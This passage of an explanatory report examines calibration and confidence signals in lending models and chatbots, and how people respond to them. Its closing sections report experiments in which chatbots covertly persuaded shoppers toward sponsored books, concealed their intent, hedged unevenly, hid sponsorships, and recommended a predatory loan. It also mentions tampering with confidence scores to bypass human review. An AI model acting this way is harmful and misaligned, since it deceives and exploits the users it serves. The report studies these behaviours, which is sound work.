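For a single model, the most effective step was to add a few unrelated images (photographs of textures) to the recalibration data. For an ensemble, it was to calibrate each member before averaging. The earlier advice was to recalibrate the ensemble as a whole, but under shift, the underconfidence that comes from averaging calibrated members can offset the overconfidence that shift tends to cause. This would also explain the study's finding that methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data. A lender that chooses such a method accepts overly cautious estimates under normal conditions in order to get better-calibrated ones when conditions change.

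### Economic shocks and late outcomes

The most serious shift for a lender may not show up in its applicants' files. If the same kinds of people apply in a recession but default more often, ensemble members agree just as much as before, and a model that measures distance from its training data doesn't flag them as unusual. The lender can detect the error only from new outcomes, which arrive late. Default models commonly predict whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind within 12 months of receiving the loan. *PDx* (2025), a study of default models in digital lending, points out that such a model is already relying on year-old data when it goes into use.

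Such errors can also lead models to overestimate risk, as they did during the pandemic. When US unemployment jumped in 2020, credit models predicted a large rise in defaults because defaults had risen in earlier surges of unemployment. By August, that rise had not happened. In *COVID-19 Broke My Credit Loss Model*, deRitis (2020) points to government stimulus, which supported incomes and which the models did not account for. These were forecasts of credit losses, but a lender that raised every applicant's estimated risk to match them would have refused people who would have repaid.

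There is less evidence on predictions for individual loans. In a master's thesis, Sugandhita (2022) tested mortgage default models on data from 2020 and found that their predictive performance fell substantially, which could mean worse ranking, worse calibration or both. Adding economic indicators improved the predictions only slightly.

Even after new outcomes arrive, the right correction depends on what changed, as *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) explains. Suppose a lender's default rate rises from 8% to 15%. One possibility is that riskier people are applying, while people with any given file are as likely to default as before. The model's predictions then need no correction. Another possibility is that defaulters' files look the way they always did, and so do repayers' files, but a larger share of borrowers default. Bayes' rule then multiplies every applicant's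 odds of default by

(0.15 / 0.85) ÷ (0.08 / 0.92) ≈ 2.03.

A stated risk of 7% becomes about 13%. With the earlier payoffs, the loan's expected gain of 3 becomes an expected loss of about 3. The default rate alone doesn't show which correction is right, but the model's average prediction for the new borrowers helps. If riskier applicants explain the whole change and the model was calibrated, its average prediction also rises to 15%. In the second case, it rises by less.

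A shock also affects the next model, because the lender will train it on records from an unusual period. *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring* (2025) proposes estimating how defaults vary with a loan's age and with the economic environment, then using those estimates to adjust the records before training. The resulting scores for US mortgages kept their predictive power despite the pandemic data. This adjustment works only after the event, so it doesn't help people who apply during the shock.

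### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

A language model can make a confident mistake on a question it usually answers correctly. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for such cases in three families of open models, using two large collections of factual questions:

1. Ask each question six times. Take the model's most likely answer once and sample the other five with some randomness.
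2. Count the model as knowing the answer if all six replies are right, and as not knowing it if all six are wrong. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between.
3. Ask the known questions again with a different introduction, such as an instruction to be accurate or a hesitant request for help.
4. Collect the questions that the model now gets wrong.
5. Measure the model's certainty in each wrong answer.

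After the introduction was changed, the models got 3% to 14% of the known questions wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the Arctic fox after being instructed to be truthful and accurate.

Six right answers suggest that a model has learned a fact, but don't prove it. To check, the researchers shifted the network's internal signals away from the pattern typical of wrong answers and toward the pattern typical of right ones. This adds no new facts, so it should help mainly when the model has already learned the answer. On one question set, it corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of errors on unknown ones. The gap supports the classification of questions as known or unknown, although most errors on known questions remained.

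Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a set with equal numbers of each. These cut-offs classed between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions as certain, depending on the model, measure and question set.

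That range is a share of the errors that a new introduction causes on questions the model knows, not of all answers. If a new introduction makes a model miss 10% of the questions it knows, and it is highly certain of 30% of those wrong answers, it gives a confident wrong answer to 3 in every 100 known questions. A stricter cut-off would let through fewer confident errors but would also mark more right answers as doubtful.

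Any imperfect measure of certainty will rate some wrong answers as certain, so these cases could have been due to chance. The researchers therefore checked whether the same questions produced confident errors under different introductions. They measured the overlap between two lists of errors as the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. When certainty was measured by token probability, the lists of confident errors in one question set overlapped by 26% to 41%, compared with 5% to 14% for random selections of errors of the same size. Some questions seem to repeatedly lead a given model to make confident errors.

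Confidence-based safeguards did badly on these errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested systems that abstain when certainty is low. These systems missed a notable share of the errors on known questions, and those that judged certainty by the diversity of sampled answers missed the most. In *HACK*, prompting the model to reflect on its answer or abstain caught the fewest confident errors. Probes caught the most, and training a probe on extra examples of confident errors improved the result by a few points.

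The comparison is partly circular, because a method that relies on certainty will miss errors selected for their certainty. It is still a useful warning, because certainty-based methods scored well across all answers in the same experiments, and a company that tested only overall accuracy would have missed the weakness.

The models in both studies were small and are now old. The largest, Gemma 2 with 27 billion weights, was as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-weight version, or slightly more so. Training to follow instructions, which commercial chatbots also receive, made certainty a worse guide to correctness. In one test, the original Mistral model assigned a probability of at least 50% to about 20% of its errors, while the instruction-trained version assigned at least 90% to about the same share.

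These rates may not carry over to current commercial models, but those models do make confident errors. On ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's Brier score was about what a model with the same accuracy would get by claiming 90% confidence in every answer. The test did not check whether the model could have answered the missed questions if they had been worded differently, so it does not show how many of the model's errors were the kind *HACK* describes.

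Rewording a question helps more with these errors than repeating it, because the model may give the right answer after a different introduction. Asking a second chatbot may also help more with these errors than with those that many models share. Even on questions that both models in a pair could answer, their errors overlapped by only 0.09 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. A company with access to a model's internal signals can also use a probe to detect these errors. A probe trained on errors from one introduction worked almost as well on errors from others.

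### Facts the user never supplied

A chatbot's answer can be right for most people who ask a question but wrong for a particular user whose prompt omits a fact that would change the answer. For example, a retiree might not mention that her younger spouse is in poor health, or someone asking about a pension withdrawal might leave out their tax status.

Let z be the missing fact and a the chatbot's answer. The chance that the answer suits a person who sends this prompt is

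P(a is right) = Σ P(z | prompt) × R(a, z),

where the sum covers every possible value of z, and R is 1 if the answer is right for someone with that value and 0 if it isn't. Sampling the prompt again shows how much a varies. The risk to the user comes from how much z varies, and every sample starts from the same prompt without it.

Suppose waiting to claim a benefit is right for 80% of the people who send a certain question, and claiming now is right for the other 20%. A chatbot could recommend waiting in all ten sampled answers. Its semantic entropy would then be zero, although the advice is wrong for one person in five. If the chatbot stated 80% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated across everyone who asks, but a retiree couldn't tell from that figure which group she belongs to.

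A question about the spouse could tell the two groups apart. Suppose that, compared with claiming now, waiting gains 10,000 for each person in the first group and costs each person in the second 20,000. Advising everyone to wait is then worth 0.8 × 10,000 − 0.2 × 20,000, or 4,000 per person on average. A chatbot that first asks about the spouse can advise the second group to claim now, which raises the average to 8,000. The question therefore adds an average of 4,000 per person, which easily justifies the few seconds it takes to answer.

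On AbstentionBench, reasoning models often invented a missing fact instead of asking for it. Consumers' questions may be harder because what they omit can be less obvious. A model that had learned to notice that the benchmark's question about a dog's dose omits the dog's weight could still miss the gap in the retiree's question, which looks complete.

Changing a fact in a prompt can show whether the advice depends on it, which repeating the same prompt can't. A user, or the company's software, can ask the question once with a healthy spouse and once with an ill one. If the advice changes, the fact may matter and is worth investigating. Someone has to think of the spouse's health first, though a company could keep a list of facts that often change financial advice. A change in the advice also doesn't show that the fact should matter. For example, GPT-5.2's advice on stocks changed with the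 user's stated gender.

It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a model made a mistake or lacked a fact. Financial Express reports that three hikers used Google's Gemini to plan a climb of Mount Shasta in California. According to the county sheriff, the chatbot advised them to take much less food and water than they needed. They had planned an eight-hour ascent but didn't reach the summit until 7 pm, and spent the night in a canyon before their rescue. A slow party could run dangerously short on supplies that would suit a fast one. The newspaper says it is unclear how much the hikers and their exchange with Gemini contributed.

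### Pressure and tampering

Users can also give a chatbot false information. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy, and a false claim has more chances to influence the answer in a long conversation.

Rodriguez, Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeating false statements leads language models to accept them, according to Financial Express. They wrote 100 false statements, such as that a square has five sides, and repeated them to seven models, up to 50 times in one conversation. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first, but after 50 repetitions it accepted 18. In 34 of 100 sequences, it rejected a claim, accepted it and then rejected it again.

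The newer models agreed with false statements much less often. Under repeated exposure, the rate ranged from 12.3% for GPT-3.5 to about 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is no longer current. But most people who ask about money are more likely to be wrong about the rules of a particular pension scheme than about how many sides a square has, and the models were more likely to accept false claims about subjects with little information online.

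Milder pressure had a small effect in *HACK*. One introduction contained spelling mistakes and described a student who only needed to pass a test. Compared with realistic, neutral introductions, it raised Llama's error rate on known questions from 10.6% to 13.9% on one question set, and Gemma's from 3.7% to 4.2% on the other. So most of these errors didn't require any pressure.

Both studies measured how pressure changes a chatbot's answers, but not how it changes the confidence the chatbot states. Agreement between samples is a poor safeguard here. If a user has claimed several times that a withdrawal is tax-free, every new sample in that conversation is generated after those same claims, so the replies may agree because the user has repeated the error. Asking "are you sure?" is also a weak check, because a sycophantic model may change its answer whether or not the user is right.

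A new conversation removes the pressure. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, corrected all of their own false replies when the researchers showed them those replies in new conversations. A user who has been arguing with a chatbot about tax should therefore start a new conversation and ask a question that doesn't suggest the answer.

Outsiders can also tamper with confidence scores. They could lower the scores to deny people service, as a model's owner could, or raise them on wrong answers so that those answers no longer reach a human reviewer. Routine accuracy tests would detect neither change. A company that uses confidence to decide which cases to refer should check calibration, failure detection and referral rates as often as accuracy, on labelled cases that outsiders can't alter.

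## Do people decide better when they see a model's confidence?

Even an accurate confidence score protects people only if it changes what they do. Researchers test whether it does by giving people a model's advice with and without a score and measuring three outcomes. Trust is how much a person believes the model, usually measured with a questionnaire or a bet. Appropriate reliance means following the model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Final accuracy is how often the person's own decision is right.

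One outcome can improve without the others. A person who follows every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time relies on it inappropriately in a quarter of cases, but still does better than someone who ignores the model and is right 65% of the time.

### When a score can help

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 tax questions, half with 90% confidence and half with 60%. If both figures are calibrated, it gets 45 + 30 = 75 right, and so does a user who follows every answer. A user who would get 70% of the 60% half right alone can answer those questions themselves and follow the chatbot on the rest, which gives 45 + 35 = 80. A user who would get only 55% of them right should still follow every answer, so seeing the chatbot's confidence doesn't improve their accuracy.

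A user who knows nothing about tax can still benefit from a confidence score if they can act differently when the chatbot is unsure. Suppose a wrong answer costs £1,000 and an accountant, who is always right, charges £200 per question. Without the score, each answer has a 25% chance of being wrong. That is an expected loss of £250, so the user does better to hire the accountant every time. With the score, the user pays £200 for each doubtful question and accepts an expected loss of £100 on each confident one. If half the questions are doubtful, the average cost falls from £200 to £150.

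The first user needs knowledge that the model lacks and the second needs an alternative to following it. Many experiments give people neither.

### Better reliance, same accuracy

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in US census records earned more than $50,000 a year. Each record listed eight facts, such as age and occupation. After 20 practice records, participants judged 40 more. They made their own prediction first, then chose between it and the model's. Half of them saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. Participants earned 5 cents for each correct final prediction and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

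Participants who saw no confidence score chose the model's prediction about equally often whatever its confidence. Those who saw the score chose the prediction more often when the model's confidence was above 80%. Showing the score therefore helped people rely on the model more when it was more reliable, but it made no significant difference to their final accuracy.

The likely reason is that participants had little to add. They were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the model, and they were less accurate than the model at every level of its confidence, even when it was unsure. When it was confident, they mostly agreed with it already. The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage by training a second model without marital status, the most informative input, and telling those participants that they knew something the model didn't. This didn't significantly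 change how much they relied on the model.

Participants also had no other way to act on doubt, such as skipping a record or paying for a second opinion. With only nine people in each of eight combinations of conditions, the experiment could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan, in which the model was right 87% of the time and people only 51%. The displays raised people's final accuracy, but they also made people accept the model's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. When a model is far better than its users, anything that increases trust will raise accuracy, so a gain in accuracy doesn't prove that people learned to spot the model's mistakes.

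### Most people miss a miscalibrated score

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people which of three cities a photograph showed. Participants answered, saw an AI system's suggestion with a percentage confidence, and then gave a final answer. The system was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its stated confidence averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

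| Average confidence shown | Participants who noticed the mismatch | Suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 28.6% | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | – | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 26.2% | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

*Results from Li and colleagues, with 42 people in each group.*

Overstating or understating the model's confidence by ten percentage points removed about 40% of the benefit of showing it. People accepted more wrong suggestions from the overconfident system and rejected more correct ones from the underconfident system. All three groups reported about the same level of trust, so a user survey about trust would not have revealed the problem.

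In a second experiment of the same size, the researchers told participants whether the system was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters now recognised a miscalibrated score. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions from the overconfident system, but they also trusted its predictions less, even though these were as accurate as before, and rejected more correct ones. The accuracy of their final decisions didn't improve significantly. People who are warned that a score is too high apparently still don't know how much to discount it. It seems better to correct the score before anyone sees it, which often requires fitting only a single temperature parameter.

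Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found a more favourable result in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI system's advice, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The system was right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot study were right on about 26%.

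Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the confidence label matched whether the advice was correct, but by only 2 when it didn't. When correct advice had a low-confidence label, people who had started with a wrong answer more often stayed wrong than switched to the right one. More of them switched when the label showed high confidence. Wrong advice with a high-confidence label also did harm, though most people whose first answer was right kept it.

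The 20-point gain is closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of what real confidence scores would achieve. The researchers called a label calibrated if it was high for right advice and low for wrong advice, so these labels separated right from wrong perfectly. Real scores don't do this even when they are calibrated, since about one in ten answers scored at 90% will be wrong. The calibrated and miscalibrated labels also appeared on different puzzles, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gain.

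### Confident errors and the slow return of trust

People who use a system repeatedly can learn what its confidence scores mean. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, using a betting game with 297 participants. Each saw 60 invented questions that nobody could know the answers to, with a simulated AI system's answer and its confidence. For each question, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the result.

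The system was normally right 70% of the time, so someone who accepted every answer would have judged 70% of cases correctly. Participants who saw only normal questions reached about 92%, although they knew nothing about the subject. Their only guide was the system's confidence score, and when it made them doubt an answer, they could bet that the answer was wrong.

These normal scores weren't calibrated by the usual definition, although the researchers describe them that way. Right answers had stated confidence between 45% and 85%, and wrong ones between 20% and 55%, so every answer above 55% was right. The expected calibration error is about 0.27, which is very poor. Participants did well because the score separated right from wrong answers and because feedback after each question taught them how to read it.

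Other groups saw ten normal questions, then one or more wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then normal questions again.

| Confident errors shown | Winnings from question 19 onward | Average bet, last 20 questions | Correct judgements, last 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 207 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 188 cents | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 5 | 158 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% |
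| 9 | 118 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% |

*Selected results from Dhuliawala and colleagues.*

After a model made five confident errors, people's ability to tell which of its answers were right had almost recovered by the last 20 questions, but they still bet less on them and earned less. A single confident error had no statistically significant effect on bets. Five right answers given with very low confidence also reduced winnings, though by less than five confident errors did. When the confident errors were all in mathematics, people also bet less on trivia questions.

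Some caution after five confident errors is reasonable, since participants couldn't know the system had returned to normal. The finding also depends on people discovering the errors. Someone who never learns that a chatbot's pension advice was wrong may go on trusting it too much for years.

### Reading confidence from a chatbot's prose

Consumers seldom see a confidence score beside a chatbot's answer, so they infer confidence from the wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old.

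Readers of the models' explanations barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' token probabilities did much better, at 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about reliability that the explanations didn't convey. Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Readers would probably overestimate less on easier questions.

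A second set of experiments varied the certainty expressed in the model's explanations (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and their length. They ranged from a bare statement of about nine words to explanations with a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Readers responded strongly to the hedges. Longer explanations also made them more confident but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

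Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot whose hedging matched the model's internal confidence by keeping only the ratings in which the two happened to agree. In these ratings, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The result is promising, but no participant used a chatbot that hedged this way throughout.

Better estimates might not have led to better answers either. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's. Those advised by GPT-3.5 were right 51% of the time, compared with 52% for the model. When participants overruled either of the two models used for these questions, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Like the census participants, they had little relevant knowledge of their own.

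### The disappearing "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI affects people's willingness to decline to answer when they lack the relevant knowledge. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform. They could always leave an answer blank or say they didn't know.

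The researchers chose the questions because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time, so the results don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the questions correctly, though all those tested failed on the hardest.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a repeat with prerecorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. Across the conditions without payment for accuracy, people working alone were right 27.5% of the time and people with AI 9.2%. AI led people to give wrong answers both to questions they would otherwise have declined and to questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. Only one experiment asked participants how confident they were in their own answers. When no money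 was at stake, their confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

Small payments helped a little. In some groups, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and declining cost nothing, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 50%. When the researchers repeated this rule at every question, people with AI declined 8% of questions instead of 2%, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. People without AI declined 41% under the same rule. If accuracy is measured as a share of all questions, people with AI lost about 6 cents per question and those without it lost about half a cent.

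Showing the advice automatically had much the same effect as letting people ask for it. Without payments, people declined 35% of the time when they saw no AI advice and 1% of the time when it appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

Participants didn't know the questions had been chosen to make the model fail, and someone used to accurate chatbots had some reason to believe its answers. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that, because the model's advice was nearly always wrong, relying on it can't have been sensible delegation. They acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the effect is as large when the advice is usually right.

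The advice also came without a confidence score. IBM Think, which interviewed Capraro, notes that the preprint has not been peer reviewed and that the study tested no safeguards, such as uncertainty labels. The experiments show how readily people accept a fluent answer without a warning, but not whether a warning would have made them less likely to do so.

### The case for an exaggerated score

If people misread calibrated scores, a company could adjust the scores to help them decide better. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes evidence from Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou that presenting a model as more confident than it is can make people's final decisions more accurate. Their experiment is the best-known argument for deliberately uncalibrated scores.

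People often give advice too little weight, so exaggerated confidence can lead them to better decisions. Suppose a chatbot recommends a pension transfer that is worthwhile only if the advice has at least a 70% chance of being right. The true chance is 80%. The user, knowing nothing relevant, starts at 50% and moves only halfway toward whatever figure the chatbot shows. If it shows the true 80%, the user moves to 65% and wrongly rejects the advice, whereas an exaggerated 95% would move them to 72.5%, enough to accept it.

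Raising confidence scores to offset people's tendency to discount advice fails for readers who don't discount it. If the company adds 15 points to every score, advice with a 60% chance of being right appears as 75%, and someone who takes that figure at face value will make a transfer they should have refused. The assumption that people discount advice is also doubtful for chatbots. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about a third of the way toward a human adviser's view, but their own participants deferred to AI far more than that.

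An exaggerated confidence score could improve a single decision but make later ones worse, because people who use the model repeatedly may discover the exaggeration. Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction between their findings and those of Vodrahalli's team, who did not study how miscalibration affects people over time.

Fregosi and colleagues object that adjusting confidence scores to change people's behaviour threatens transparency and may encourage over-reliance, especially where a person remains accountable for the decision. The objection is stronger in commerce, where a company could adjust scores to increase sales rather than to help people choose better. Anyone with the records can at least check a score that hasn't been altered to influence people against actual outcomes.

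### What a prediction set leaves to the reader

A prediction set, the list of possible answers that conformal prediction produces, shows uncertainty without a number. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe some advantages of this format in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. A short list can show a doctor that several diagnoses fit a photograph of a skin condition, and draw attention to any the doctor might have overlooked. People can also use their own knowledge to rule out some of the options.

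Their main criticism is that a set doesn't show how likely each of its members is, so the best way to use it is undefined. Suppose a symptom checker lists every cause with a probability of at least 15%. One patient has an 80% chance of indigestion and a 20% chance of angina, and another has a 50% chance of each. Both see the same two causes. If a hospital test carries a loss of 30 and missing angina a loss of 100, testing is worthwhile only when the chance of angina exceeds 30%. Only the second patient should have the test, but neither can tell from the list whether to have it.

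A very cautious patient would act on the worst possibility and take the test in both cases. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that prediction sets are optimal for people who decide this way. Most people don't want to treat every listed possibility as equally urgent, and for them calibrated probabilities are more useful, provided the model can supply them.

People may also forget that the guarantee holds only on average. Even some researchers in applied fields have called such sets "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty, and a patient is unlikely to understand the guarantee better than they do.

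Hullman and colleagues call the value of prediction sets for human decisions elusive, and part of the difficulty is measuring it. Many experiments on AI advice count how often the final decision matched the outcome. But a doctor who orders a test for a likely melanoma makes a sensible choice even if the patient turns out to have psoriasis. Counting right answers also treats all mistakes as equally serious. A confidence display could leave accuracy unchanged and still help people by shifting their mistakes to cases where little is at stake. Unlike the census task, the betting game captured some of this because participants could bet less when unsure.

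### Numbers, labels and hedges

None of these experiments compared numbers, labels and hedges directly, so any ranking of the three is tentative. There is stronger evidence that showing some indication of confidence is better than showing none. Without a score, the census participants relied on the model equally whether its confidence was high or low, and readers of ordinary chatbot explanations could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

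Numbers allow the most precise decisions. A user who should hire an accountant when the chance of error exceeds 20% can apply that rule to a stated confidence of 75%, but not to "I am somewhat sure". But people interpret numbers differently. Fregosi and colleagues chose labels partly because 75% had counted as high confidence in one earlier study and medium in another. With labels, users don't have to interpret a percentage, but the company chooses the threshold, and it may not know how much a mistake would harm the user.

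Hedges fit naturally into a chatbot's reply and clearly affect readers, but they are easy to produce without measuring uncertainty. A model told to sound unsure will do so whether its answer is right or wrong, and the reader can't tell whether a hedge is based on a measurement or is just habitual wording. A long explanation can also restore the confidence that a hedge was meant to lower.

Explanations of individual predictions may not be a good substitute for a confidence score. In a follow-up with nine people, Zhang and colleagues replaced the score with a chart of how each fact had affected the prediction. Participants relied on the model about equally whether its confidence was high or low. Another option is to show the system's overall record. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes a study in which a model's stated and observed accuracy affected trust much more than the confidence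 attached to each prediction. An overall record can help a consumer decide whether to use a chatbot at all, but it doesn't show which answers need checking.

### How closely do the tasks resemble consumer choices?

Most of these participants were online volunteers or paid workers who answered questions about photographs, puzzles, films or strangers' incomes, for a few cents at most. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a field study of gig drivers using an AI decision aid, notes that research on trust under uncertainty has generally used hypothetical or low-stakes situations. The drivers had their own earnings at stake, so their position was much closer to a consumer's.

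Some of the differences may help consumers. Higher stakes may make people more careful, as small payments did in the film experiments. Consumers can also consult other sources. Most of the AI users in Yonder's UK survey said they did, though surveys can overstate such checking.

Participants in the betting game learned within seconds whether each answer was right, and this feedback taught them to interpret a badly calibrated confidence score. Someone who follows pension advice may wait decades for such feedback, so they would need a score that is calibrated from the start.

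Consumers also often have information the model lacks, which was mostly not true of the census participants. The retiree knows that her spouse is sick, which would change the chatbot's advice, but she can't tell from a stated confidence of 80% that her spouse's health is the reason for doubt. A reply that named the missing fact would let her use what she knows. These experiments tested scores, labels and general hedges, but not replies that name a missing fact.

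## Can confidence signals catch manipulative recommendations?

A recommender's confidence score can refer to several different events, and the company that builds the recommender chooses which one. For one book, an online shop could estimate any of these:

| Event predicted | Example probability | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The shopper clicks on the book | 30% | Click records |
| The shopper buys it | 12% | Sales records |
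| The description is accurate | 98% | Someone who has read the book |
| The buyer is glad of the purchase a month later | 55% | A later survey of buyers |

All four figures can be calibrated at the same time, but you can't judge the calibration of one by checking another. A shop has most reason to predict clicks and purchases, because they bring in revenue and are recorded within minutes. Even the figure in the last row doesn't measure whether another book would have pleased the buyer more, which no record of a single purchase can show.

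Better calibration can make a recommendation worse for the shopper. Suppose a shop earns $1 on book A and $3 on book B, and it recommends whichever has the higher expected profit. The shopper would buy A with probability 30% and B with probability 20%, but the shop's model estimates 70% for A. The expected profit then appears to be $0.70 for A and $0.60 for B, so the shop recommends A. Recalibrating the model lowers A's expected profit to $0.30, and the shop switches to B, the book the shopper is less likely to want.

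### An experiment with sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how far a chatbot can shift what people choose. In two preregistered experiments (with predictions and methods published in advance), a total of 2,012 US e-book readers each picked a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others.

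One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other groups talked to a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the placement group, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other chatbot groups, the researchers told it to persuade people to take a sponsored book.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
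|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (could be chance) |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasion with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Persuasion with orders to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

*Results from Salvi and colleagues. The detection score is the share of the products a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, counting as zero anyone who noticed no bias.*

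Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, since the gap between search and chat placement could be chance, but persuasion more than doubled the rate. The five models did not differ significantly, so the effect doesn't depend on one company's product.

Most people didn't notice that the chatbot was steering them because they never suspected it. Only 22.3% of the persuasion group reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot had promoted. When the chatbot was instructed to conceal its intent, 14.6% reported bias. It persuaded fewer people under that instruction, but still far more than neutral descriptions did.

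The researchers also offered each participant $1 instead of the book. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups could be chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created real conviction, because people talked into a book they didn't want would have readily given it up. That is plausible, but a single yes-or-no choice at one price is a coarse measure of conviction, and it can't show whether participants would have liked another book better. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, roughly one in seven of those in the persuasion groups who had kept their book switched to the dollar. So the experiment gives strong evidence that the chatbots steered people's choices, but much weaker evidence about how much worse off this left them.

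### A calibrated forecast of a steered choice

Suppose the shop had a model that gave everyone in the persuasion group a 61% chance of taking a sponsored book. About 61 in 100 did, so the forecast was calibrated, yet the chatbot had steered many of them. For people who got neutral descriptions in the same chat format, the right forecast would have been 27%. The steering is the difference between the two rates:

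P(sponsored choice | persuasion) − P(sponsored choice | neutral descriptions) = 61.2% − 26.8% = 34.4 points.

Measuring the effect of persuasion requires a comparison group of people who weren't exposed to it, which a calibration check doesn't have. If a more persuasive chatbot persuaded 95 in 100 people to accept its recommendation, the shop's forecast would be more confident and could be just as well calibrated.

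Salvi and colleagues did not test confidence signals, so this example is an inference from their rates. Their transcripts suggest that a score for the truth of each claim would also have missed most of the steering. Outright fabrication was only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books, while superlatives and emotional language were 96 points more common. The chatbots also described sponsored books more confidently and wrote an average of 67 more words about each.

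The models also used doubt to persuade. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common in descriptions of books that were not sponsored, and of all the techniques, this uneven hedging had the strongest statistical link with shoppers choosing a sponsored book. The link may not be causal, because the models chose their techniques to suit each conversation. But uneven hedging is a problem for any proposal to have chatbots express uncertainty in words, because each caveat might be fair on its own while the shopper hears doubts about only some of the options.

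### When a sponsor pays for the advice

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as assistants on a simulated flight-booking site. The models' instructions encouraged them to favour certain airlines but left the decision to them. When choosing between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much, 18 of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64.1%) than to those who seemed poor (48.6%).

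The models rarely stated falsehoods about the flights, but GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 98% of the time. In another test, a user in financial trouble asked for help, and GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsor's predatory loan in 71% of trials. No real customers took part, so the tests didn't measure how many people would follow the bad advice. Still, an assistant can be rightly certain of a flight's departure time and price while recommending it for the airline's benefit.

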